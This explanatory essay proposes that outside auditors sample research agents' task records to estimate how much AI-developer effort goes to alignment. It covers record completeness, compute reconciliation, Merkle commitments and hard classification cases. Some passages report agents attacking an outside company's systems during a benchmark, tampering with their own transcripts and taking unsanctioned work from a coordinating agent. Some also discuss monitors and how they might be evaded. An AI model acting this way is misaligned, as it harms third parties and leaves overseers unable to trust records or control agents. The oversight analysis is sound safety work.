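# Auditing AI developers by sampling the tasks given to their research agents

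## The claim to be checked and the audit proposed

A task audit of research agents is a proposed way for an outside auditor to find out how an AI developer divides its automated research between making AI systems more capable and making them behave as intended. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now give much of their research and engineering to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks inside the company with little step-by-step human direction. Each task produces a task record, which stores the instruction, the steps taken, the output and the resources used. The auditor would draw a random sample of these records, sort them by kind of work, and estimate how much of the agents' effort went to each kind.

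Alignment work is meant to make AI systems act as intended or to detect when they do not. Capabilities work is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. Developers more often speak of "safety", which is usually broader than alignment. A filter that screens out questions about culturing pathogens counts as safety work even if the model behaves exactly as its developer intended, so a percentage given for safety work will tend to overstate the percentage for alignment work.

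The auditor wants to know the effort share, the fraction of the agents' total effort that goes to one kind of work. Calculating it requires a unit of effort. One option is compute, the processing done on AI chips, which developers count in operations or chip-hours. Another is the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. The choice can change the result a great deal, because launching a training run may take an agent only a few thousand tokens but use more compute than a thousand agents reading papers.

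### What research agents do, and why their assignments matter

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training, and much of it has already been handed over to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code. Research is harder to hand over, but in April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents, working in parallel, ran a safety project from start to finish. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. After 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute, a little over $22 an hour, they had recovered 97% of the performance gap in the problem, compared with the 23% that two human researchers recovered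 in a week.

One showcase project is weak evidence about what all the other agents were doing. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone in August 2026, according to Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean-language summary of figures the company released.

Agents also seem to be speeding up research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported on findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the gain came from AI itself. If managers assign nearly all of the agents to capabilities research, that research gets nearly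 all of the speed-up, and alignment research continues at something closer to its old human pace.

An even split of effort would not guarantee that safety kept pace with capabilities, either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A system that hides its misbehaviour makes it difficult to tell whether safety is improving, whereas progress in coding shows up in a score. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact, argues that researchers may have to automate alignment too if it is to keep pace, and that they would then need tools to inspect what the automated runs did. The effort share measures only input, so a high figure would be limited evidence that alignment is keeping up. The measure is still worth having because a very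 low figure would be hard to reconcile with alignment keeping up.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model in which a laboratory splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, with most of the shift coming early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% under full-speed development to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Gan assumes the starting probabilities, so these numbers show how much the split matters within the model and are not a forecast. The model's result on early commitment bears directly on an audit. Gan finds that committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows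 how well safety research works has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability, which much real alignment work may do.

Policy proposals have also started to rely on the split. Gan describes a scheme from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, that would set minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a blunter option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government might enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference (running existing models). A minimum share is much harder to police than such a pause, because someone has to distinguish safety research from other research done in the same buildings and on the same chips.

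### What developers say about the division

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes the claim in its usual form when he writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. He gives no number or unit, and he counts informing the public, which is very different from alignment research. The vagueness matters because Amodei's main argument is that the industry should slow capabilities so that risk prevention has time to catch up, and whether it is catching up depends partly on how much effort it gets.

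*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate of the extra compute its new monitoring uses. That figure covers watching models, on top of whatever the models are doing. It doesn't show how much research goes to alignment, so it can't be compared with a rival's research share. Outsiders also have reason to want more than a company's word, since in 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had then secured and did not deliver it.

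Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, days after Amodei's essay, is the fullest disclosure so far. It proposes three measures, gives a snapshot of each at Anthropic, and invites other developers to report the same measures.

The first is an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. Another AI model grades the work by level of automation. At level 3 Claude collaborates with people, at level 4 it leads, and at level 5 it works with full autonomy. Park reports that in August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, more than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the difference between collaborating and leading is who makes the consequential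 decisions, such as which direction the research should take. He also notes that agents delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. This delegation should worry an auditor more than the headline percentage, because where Claude leads, it may well have written the instructions in the records. The human decision that started the work may be several steps further up, in a parent task, the larger task from which an agent's smaller one was split off.

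The second measure concerns the oversight of agents. It reports coverage (the share of agent actions that pass through a monitor), review latency (the time that review takes), and the escalation rate (how often the system passes a case up for closer attention). In August 2026 coverage was 100%. The system blocked 0.002% of actions, or one in 50,000, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Full coverage doesn't show how much misconduct the monitor would miss, so Park lists published detection rates for known failures and independent attempts to defeat the monitor among the things outsiders would need. The 100% figure is still encouraging for a task audit, because if a monitor can see every action, the raw material for complete task records exists at the moment of the action, whether or not Anthropic keeps it afterwards.

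The third measure, the allocation of compute, comes closest to the claim at issue. Anthropic used a classifier, a program that assigns labels, to sort one week of its compute use (July 13 to 20, 2026) into categories. Safety research accounted for 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and for 12% of the compute used in the part of that research that AI led.

If AI-led research is a subset of all research, the 6% safety share is an average over the AI-led part and the rest. The AI-led part has a 12% share, so the rest must have a share below 6%. If AI led a fraction *a* of research compute, the safety share of the remainder is (6% − 12% × *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*), which is 4% when *a* is one quarter. (The fraction *a* cannot exceed one half, or the remainder would have a negative share.) An auditor who sampled only the agents' own tasks, and measured them in compute, could therefore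 make no mistakes, report a figure near 12%, and still lead readers to think that the safety share of all the developer's research is twice its actual size.

There are other reasons to treat the 6% with caution. It covers one week, and the share would presumably differ between a week with a large training run and a quiet one. It counts safety work by Anthropic's own categories, so the alignment share may be lower. Compute also understates the effort in fields whose experiments are small, since a team of fifty people studying how models deceive might use very few chips. The 6% is still useful because it is a specific figure with a stated unit and period, which is more informative than "a substantial fraction". Anthropic has added that it would expect its numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on slowing down.

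In Wheatley's report, Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The company also promised some verification by embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to internal systems. It plans to take in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their duties include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring measures such as these three. It is less clear how much they could tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted from it a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

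### Where the idea of the audit comes from

The ideas behind the audit were published before Anthropic's disclosure. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, including staff surveys, researchers' use of their time, headcounts, incidents in which AI systems subvert their overseers, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also observed that AI systems generate extensive logs and other intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. Any task audit depends on this. Nobody would tolerate continuous monitoring of human researchers or find it practical, but a company can monitor its agents this way. Before automation, an outsider who wanted to know how a laboratory divided its effort had to ask the staff or count them, but now much of that effort leaves written records.

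Their Metric 12, the distribution of compute, would quantify that trail. One classifier would label the company's computing jobs and another would label the logs of its internal agents. Chan and colleagues rate the data as highly sensitive and warn that outsiders will find it hard to verify figures a company has collected itself, but they list the metric among those a company could track with relatively little trouble. For governments, they suggest confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and they allow that some metrics might go only to third-party auditors or key officials. They classify Metric 12 as an indicator of how far automation has gone, so checking a company's claims about alignment would be a somewhat different use of it.

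Classifiers can label every record, but somebody has to check the classifier, and no team of people can read the output of 30,000 agents, so the checkers need a sample. Park's conditions for outside verification of Anthropic's compute figures include publishing the category definitions with the numbers and re-running the classifier on a random subsample. Re-running the classifier would catch a company that had misreported its results, but it would not expose the classifier's systematic errors, because the second run would repeat them. For an independent check, the auditors need to sort the sampled records themselves, following a codebook of written rules that assign tasks to categories.

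The most direct proposal is Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on November 17, 2026. It describes a four-step scheme for verifying that companies have moved compute away from capabilities.

First, each company logs everything its chips do. An entry for a research job lists the owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and the datasets. It also links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs and agents the job started. An entry for internal use of a model includes the transcript, unless the company has promised not to retain the data. Together, these entries are close to task records, and an auditor could follow the links from a small task to its parent.

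Next, the company converts its various chips into a common unit and sorts the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities, using AI classification and manual checks. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. In their illustrative breakdown, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and non-capabilities research takes 4%. Excluding compute that serves customers, runs safeguards or sits idle, non-capabilities work makes up just under 6% of research, about the same share that Anthropic reported for safety using its own categories. This similarity is not reassuring, because Anthropic's 6% could include projects that improve both safety and capabilities, which Dean and Larsen would count as capabilities research.

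The company then publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled at random with probability proportional to the compute each used. Under the proposal, the disclosure would go through a channel that punishes false statements, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires of developers, and later moving to financial filings. Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the whole disclosure.

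This scheme is close to the audit described at the outset, but its purpose differs. The published sample comes only from projects that the company has already classed as non-capabilities. That suits the scheme's main aim of detecting capabilities work labelled as safety, but it cannot by itself yield an effort share, because nobody samples the projects classed as capabilities. The method may also be too imprecise for measuring alignment effort. Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline method is too weak to verify a slowdown against companies with a strong motive to cheat, and that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%. In their example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, a change that would still be clear with an error of 6 percentage points. But if the error does mean percentage points of total compute, it is larger than the entire 4% that they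 give to non-capabilities research, so a method that could confirm a slowdown might still be unable to show whether a company's alignment effort had doubled or vanished.

There is at least a first draft of one half of the codebook. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, published the same day, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed rules for deciding which uses of compute count as capabilities, though they conceded that no classification could perfectly track what improves capabilities.

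Nobody appears to have published a complete design that combines these parts, in which an outside auditor samples the agents' tasks across both kinds of work and reports an effort share with a margin of error. No auditor appears to have completed such an audit either. The missing pieces include a unit of effort suited to agents that both write text and launch large computing jobs, and a settled rule for counting small tasks that serve both alignment and capabilities projects, such as repairing a data loader that both teams use.

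### The argument for the audit

The case for going ahead despite those gaps has six premises. The first four concern whether the task records contain the answer, and the last two concern whether anyone outside the company will learn it.

1. The records are complete. The full list, meaning the complete set of task records from which the auditor draws the sample (statisticians call it the sampling frame), leaves out no substantial body of agent work, including work on chips or models that belong to somebody else.
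2. Auditors can sort the tasks. Given a codebook, different auditors put most tasks in the same category, and the disputed ones take up too little effort to change the result.
3. The records show what the tasks were for. An auditor who reads an instruction, together with its parent task where necessary, can tell which kind of work it served.
4. A sample yields a usable estimate. A number of records that auditors can actually read gives an effort share precise enough to test what the developer has claimed.
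5. The developer can let auditors in without serious commercial harm. Task records describe unreleased research, and the auditors can work with them without passing anything of value to competitors.
6. The auditors can report what they find. If the developer holds a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an assessor's published report, the right does not extend to the effort share itself or to the reasons for doubting it.

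If all six hold, an outside auditor can tell the public, within a known margin of error, how much of a developer's automated research goes to alignment.

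## What a task record contains and whether the records are complete

No one can judge whether a company's list of task records is complete without first defining what a record contains and where a task ends. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to test whether a new training dataset makes a model more likely to hide its mistakes, and to write up the result. The agent reads about earlier experiments, writes some code, launches a few small training runs, questions the resulting models and produces a six-page report.

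There is little public evidence about how developers record such work. The most detailed account comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw, including about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the reasoning and actions of a single agent run. Those agents were being tested, not doing research, so their records are only a rough guide to what OpenAI keeps for its research agents.

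For the researcher's request, a full task record would have eleven fields.

| Field | What it would hold here | Public evidence that developers keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The researcher's request | METR could report what OpenAI had told its agents to do |
| Standing instructions | Rules for every agent, such as which machines it may use | Little, though a model has to receive such rules in order to follow them |
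| Requester | The researcher, or the agent that passed the work on | Little; Dean and Larsen propose listing each job's owner |
| Project code | The team or budget that pays for the work | Little |
| Parent task | A link to the larger task, if there is one | Little; Dean and Larsen propose such links |
| Reasoning text | The agent's written working as it decides what to do | METR read it in raw form |
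| Tool calls | Each command, search or file edit, with the response | METR read these in the same transcripts |
| Output | The six-page report | Probably in the transcript, since the agent wrote it |
| Code merged | Changes that entered the company's shared code | Anthropic knows Claude's share of all merged code |
| Experiments launched | The small training runs | Anthropic sorts its computing work by category |
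| Tokens and chip-hours | What the agent read and wrote, and the processing that it and its experiments used | Anthropic has published shares of compute for one week |

Developers evidently can keep the text of what agents do. There is much less evidence that they record which person, budget or larger task each task belongs to. An auditor needs this information because a command to edit a file looks the same whoever asked for it. Companies presumably hold it somewhere, since they have to control who uses their chips, but they may not store it with the transcript. Merged code may also lack a link to the task that produced it. Anthropic's 80% figure for Claude's share of merged code requires a record of authorship, but not a record of which task produced each change.

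Anthropic reported that safety research took 12% of the compute in AI-led research, which suggests that the company has some way of connecting agents to the chips they use. To produce the figure, it had to work out which compute AI-led research had used, though it may have relied on a classifier to estimate this.

Task records may not show when an agent did each part of its work. The transcripts at OpenAI gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the action times within the time and compute available, so the investigators built their own method for estimating them and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. An auditor would have the same problem with any agent that worked across the end of an audit period. If an agent runs from March 20 to April 10, somebody has to decide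 how much of its work belongs to the first quarter.

### Where one task ends

Suppose the agent in the example starts 240 sub-agents to grade the models' answers, and each sub-agent grades 20 answers as separate tasks. One human instruction has become 241 sessions (a session is one agent's run from start to finish) and 4,800 grading tasks. Another researcher asks an agent to make training faster. That agent starts nine sub-agents, and each tries ten changes to the code, which makes 10 sessions and 90 small tasks.

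If these two projects were the whole company and everything were reported accurately, alignment would account for 50% of the instructions, 96% of the sessions and 98% of the smallest tasks. Its share of chip-hours might be under 5% if the faster-training project launched large runs.

METR's own inquiry grew in much the same way. Its investigators had seven questions and gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. In six days, the agents used roughly $400,000 of credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Their work could fairly be counted as one task, seven, or many thousands.

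One advantage of counting instructions is that they closely reflect human decisions, so they show what the company chose to work on. But a single instruction can cover anything from correcting a typo to running three months of experiments. Instructions are least useful as a unit where research is most automated, because a person may write one sentence and then nothing for months while an agent leads the work.

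Sessions are easier to collect because developers' systems already seem to store one transcript per run, but their length depends on software settings. A company that restarts its agents every hour will have far more sessions than one that lets them run for a week, even if both do the same research. Long sessions are also hard to read. Most of the transcripts at OpenAI were very long, often many millions of tokens, which is more than a person could read in a month.

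An agent's task can also change after the session's opening instruction. The agents in the OpenAI incident had all or nearly all begun with exercises from the same benchmark, but many later took work from one another. In 9 of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, the agent had at some point received an assignment that traced back, directly or through others, to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had not sanctioned this, and well-behaved research agents may stay closer to their instructions, but ordinary research agents also pass work to one another. One parent link per session is therefore not enough if the agent changes tasks partway through.

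The smallest tasks are the easiest for an auditor to read, but they are nearly useless alone. "Grade this answer from 1 to 5" could belong to either project in the example, and only the parent task would show which. Counting the smallest tasks also rewards a company for splitting alignment work into smaller tasks.

A sensible compromise is to keep the whole tree of tasks. Auditors could sample sessions, follow the links up to the instruction that started the work, and go down to the smaller tasks when a session has changed direction. They should then measure effort in a quantity such as chip-hours rather than the number of tasks, because splitting a task in two doesn't change the chip-hours, provided the records don't count the same hour twice.

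### How work goes missing

Some omissions are accidental. An agent may start a program on another machine and then end its own session. The program may run for two days, but the transcript will include only the command that launched it. Turning off a filter for testing may also turn off the filter's log. At OpenAI, most of the transcripts appeared to lack a small amount of the agent's activity. METR attributed this partly to resets of the containers, the sealed software environments in which the agents worked. It also found that an unknown fraction of the transcripts had been cut short.

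A more ordinary problem is that companies may delete records. If a company deletes transcripts after 30 days and the auditor arrives after 90, the transcripts from the first 60 days are gone. Dean and Larsen's exception for transcripts that a company has promised not to retain is reasonable for customers' data, but it would leave a large gap in the records if it were extended to internal research. A company could delete the text and keep a stub listing the task's identity, parent, project code and chip-hours. The auditor could not classify the stub with much confidence but would know how much work was missing.

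Some work never enters the list. Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents covered only one internal platform, which implies there are others, and a team with its own cluster may have its own logging or none. A contractor may build training environments using agents on its own account and send the developer only the result and an invoice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial unit of analysis as if it were sufficient for judging the whole organisation. Presenting one platform's effort share as the whole company's would be a clear example.

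By design, task records exclude work done by people. This doesn't undermine an estimate of the agents' effort share, but it matters if the company's claim is about all its efforts, as Amodei's was. A laboratory might give its agents mostly capabilities work and keep alignment for its human staff, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside groups build time-tracking software for researchers, which would help, although researchers may dislike using it. Headcounts are a cruder measure but easier to get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data on training compute, headcount and AI usage.

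Who assembles the list matters as much as what the logs contain. OpenAI first gave METR transcripts of about 285 runs, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the limits of this set, OpenAI responded with an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that matched one simple search for use of the agents' main message board. The second set was better because it was larger and because an outsider could understand the selection rule and consider what it would miss. Neither set could be used to estimate an effort share, since the experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents and both sets picked out the ones involved in the incident.

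In both of its investigations, METR had to work with data supplied by the developer. It could request datasets from OpenAI but could not pull them from the company's systems, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access at Anthropic either. An auditor in that position needs evidence from outside the records to establish that they are complete.

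### Checking the records against the chips

The obvious outside evidence for whether task records are complete is compute usage. Every agent runs on chips that somebody pays for, and a large training run is hard to hide from whoever sends the bill. Nobody appears to have published a reconciliation of task records with metered compute, but it would work roughly as follows.

1. The auditor and the company agree on a boundary. It should take in every chip that the company owned or rented during the period, wherever the chip was, and every outside model whose use the company paid for.
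2. The auditor obtains the metered total from a source that the research teams do not control. For rented chips this can be the cloud provider's invoices. For chips that the company owns, it may have to be the log of the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips), with electricity use as a rough check.
3. The auditor adds up the chip-hours in the task records, counting each job once. If a parent task's total already includes its sub-agents, then adding the sub-agents' own totals counts them twice.
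4. The auditor subtracts from the metered total whatever does not belong to the agents' research, such as answering customers, idle time and jobs that people launched by hand.
5. The auditor compares the two figures and breaks down the gap by cluster and by week. A gap concentrated in one cluster suggests missing records, while a gap of the same size everywhere looks more like a mistake in converting units.
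6. The auditor draws a random sample of jobs from the metered side and looks for the task record that belongs to each.

METR carried out something close to the sixth step, using messages in place of chip-hours. It had the agents' transcripts and a separate copy of their main message board. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity after allowing for the missing pieces. A sample of 100 leaves some room for error. If METR had found 91 of the messages, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%. The method still tests completeness, and auditors could copy it almost unchanged.

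The size of a gap in the records limits how far they can misstate the share of agent research that goes to alignment. Suppose that the meter shows 1,000,000 chip-hours of agent research and the records account for 930,000, so the missing fraction *g* is 7%, and that alignment's share of the recorded hours, *s*, is 6%. If none of the missing work was alignment, the true share is *s*(1 − *g*), or 5.6%. If all of it was, the true share is *s*(1 − *g*) + *g*, or 12.6%. A company that wants to look responsible has no reason to hide alignment work, so the lower figure is the more worrying one, and it is only slightly below the recorded 6%. To make its alignment share look twice as large as it is by leaving out capabilities records, a company would have to omit half of all its agents' chip-hours, which should be difficult to miss.

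This helps the audit, but only for claims about compute. Agents that launch no experiments might use so few chip-hours that omitting them from the records would barely change the total, so a claim about the number of tasks could be badly wrong even when the chip-hours agree almost perfectly. The total can also agree when the labels are wrong, because recording a capabilities run under an alignment project doesn't change the sum.

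The subtraction in the fourth step is the least reliable part. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown, about a third of a company's compute serves customers, runs safeguards or sits idle, and a company could hide a lot of research in those categories. So the auditor also has to sample jobs from them and ask for evidence that the customer jobs really served customers. The agents' own tokens are also hard to convert into chip-hours. A chip typically processes requests from many agents at once, so the chip-hours assigned to each agent depend on a rule for dividing the shared time. The auditor should fix that rule in advance, because a company that chooses it afterwards can move effort from one category to another without changing any records.

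### Committing to the list in advance

Even a complete list is a poor basis for a sample if the company can change it after seeing which records the auditor wants. A cryptographic hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, offers a simple way to detect such changes. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

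The company would first close the list for the audit period, number the records and add a secret random value to each, so that outsiders could not work out a record's contents by guessing. It would compute a fingerprint for every record, combine the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprint each pair, repeating this until a single string remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The company would publish the string together with the number of records and their total chip-hours. The auditor would draw the sample only after that, using random numbers that neither side could have predicted, perhaps from a public lottery. For each record drawn, the company would hand over the record, its secret value and the few intermediate fingerprints needed to recompute the published string. With a million records, that means about 20 fingerprints per record drawn, which a laptop can check in well under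 a second.

If the company changes a record after publishing its string, the recomputed string won't match the published one. If the company claims to have lost a record, the auditor knows that the record existed and can report that the company failed to produce it. The public can't learn anything about the research from the strings.

The fingerprint can't show whether records were left off the list. A company could omit an entire cluster, compute a correct fingerprint of the rest and pass every later check against it. It could also write misleading instructions into the records before closing the list. Publishing a fingerprint every day would make both harder, because the company would have to decide what to omit or falsify that day, before it knew what an auditor would ask, and then keep its story consistent for months. Auditors would still need the chip-hour comparison to catch a missing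 cluster.

A determined company might get past both checks. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits, and auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, auditors can use these checks to find honest mistakes and careless omissions. The checks can also make deliberate fraud harder and riskier, because it would involve more people who might talk.

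Agents, as well as companies, can corrupt records. METR and Redwood Research reported from their investigation of the OpenAI incident that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts. Even when the company is honest and the fingerprint matches, auditors therefore need to compare the transcript with records that other systems write and the agent has no permission to alter, such as the scheduler's log, the history of the shared code and the bill for the chips. If these disagree with the transcript, the auditor should treat the task as unclassified until someone can explain the difference, and include its chip-hours in the margin of error.

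## Telling alignment work from capabilities work

Suppose an agent improves the program a developer uses to train its chat model on people's ratings of the model's answers. The new model follows instructions better, insults fewer people and writes better code. Whether an auditor should count the task as alignment work depends on which of three tests the auditor applies.

An auditor using the subject test classifies a task by its topic. Deception and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer) are alignment topics, and training speed is a capabilities topic. Chan and colleagues reason this way when they give interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as examples of tasks that may matter more to safety and security research than to capabilities research. The subject test is the easiest to apply because the topic usually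 appears in the record.

The intention test classifies work by why somebody wanted it done. The usual definition of alignment work, as work meant to make AI systems act as intended, is one such test. It works well for failed experiments, because they had a purpose too. But one person can have several purposes for the same work, and the record may not include any of them.

The effect test classifies work by how its result affects models' abilities. Dean and Larsen apply it when they class work that serves both alignment and capabilities as capabilities work. A developer can't avoid this test by renaming a project. But nobody knows the effect of most experiments when the agent starts them.

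### Seven hard cases

| Task | Subject test | Intention test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on human preferences | Alignment | Usually both | Both |
| Building a reward model | Depends on what it scores | Depends on the team | Usually both |
| Interpretability used to debug training | Alignment | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Safety, but not alignment | Safety, but not alignment | Little direct effect |
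| Defence against jailbreaks | Alignment | Alignment | Little gain in ability |
| Monitoring of agents | Alignment | Alignment, and less need for supervision | None on the model, but faster research |
| Repairs to shared training code | Neither | Depends on who asked | Faster work for everybody |

The opening example involves preference training. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, describes methods and datasets for training Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" as part of the team's work. Training for helpfulness is hard to classify as alignment or capabilities work because people tend to prefer answers from a more competent model, so training on their ratings rewards competence as well as good conduct.

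A reward model is a program that scores answers, and developers train the main model to earn high scores from it. Building a reward model is capabilities work if it scores whether code runs, and alignment work if it marks down answers that conceal a mistake. Many reward models presumably combine both kinds of criteria in one score, and the record may describe the task only as training the next version.

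The subject test fails most clearly on debugging tasks. Suppose the error in a large training run suddenly jumps, and an agent uses interpretability tools to trace the jump to a corrupted batch of data. The tools come from alignment research, but the task's purpose and effect are to train a stronger model. An auditor who classified tasks by subject would credit the developer with alignment effort every time a capabilities team used such tools.

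Dangerous-capability tests show whether a model could, for example, help a novice culture a pathogen. Developers run them for safety, but a model that gave such help might be doing what its user intended, so these tests fall outside alignment in the narrow sense. A test of whether a model can evade its monitor does fall within that sense, because the result bears directly on whether people would detect misbehaviour. Either kind of test can turn into capabilities work if the developer later trains a model on its problems.

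The three tests give the most similar results for work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Training the model to resist them makes it act as the developer intends and adds little to its capabilities. But a filter placed in front of the model still counts only as safety work.

Monitoring detects agents that don't act as intended, which is alignment work by definition. Yet a developer that trusts its monitor can also get more capabilities research done by leaving agents running overnight with nobody watching. An effect test that included such indirect benefits would classify nearly everything as capabilities work. Auditors also need to separate the research that goes into building a monitor from the operating cost of running it every day.

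Repairs to shared code are about neither alignment nor capabilities. If an agent makes the training code 5% faster, the alignment team's experiments run 5% faster, but most of the saved chip-hours go to whichever team uses the code most.

### Evidence on the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to settle such disputes by measurement. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They asked how far a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test problems) merely follows from its general ability.

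They took 27 base models, which had learned only to continue text, and 26 chat models, and collected their scores on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and common sense. They put the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Each model's capabilities score was its value on that combination:

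capabilities score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Here *B*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical and −100% when one reverses the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team counted any correlation below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

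| Property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Material for oversight experiments | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Calibration (knowing how sure to be) | Brier score | 95.5%, with accuracy |
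| Calibration | Root-mean-square error | 20.1%, with accuracy |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. Among the hard cases, preference training counted as capabilities work and jailbreak defence did not. The two calibration results are the most instructive because they use different measures of the same property. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so across models it mostly tracks accuracy. An agent told to improve calibration could be doing alignment or capabilities work, depending on which measure it tries to improve.

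Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which work from safety teams or famous safety researchers gets the safety label by default. This is a good reason for auditors not to classify a task by which team requested it.

These correlations are only limited evidence about tasks. More capable models tend to do better on TruthfulQA, but an auditor needs to know whether work on truthfulness makes models more capable, and a correlation can't establish that. Older children are both taller and better at reading, for example, but reading lessons don't make them taller. The correlations also come from models from 2024 and earlier, so the exact percentages are out of date.

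In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) were the exceptions, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The pattern held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

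Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method mattered more than the subject. In a regression predicting how similarly two benchmarks ranked models, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared scoring format and 0.138 for a shared concept. Some of the apparent overlap between safety and capability may therefore come from the way researchers write and score tests.

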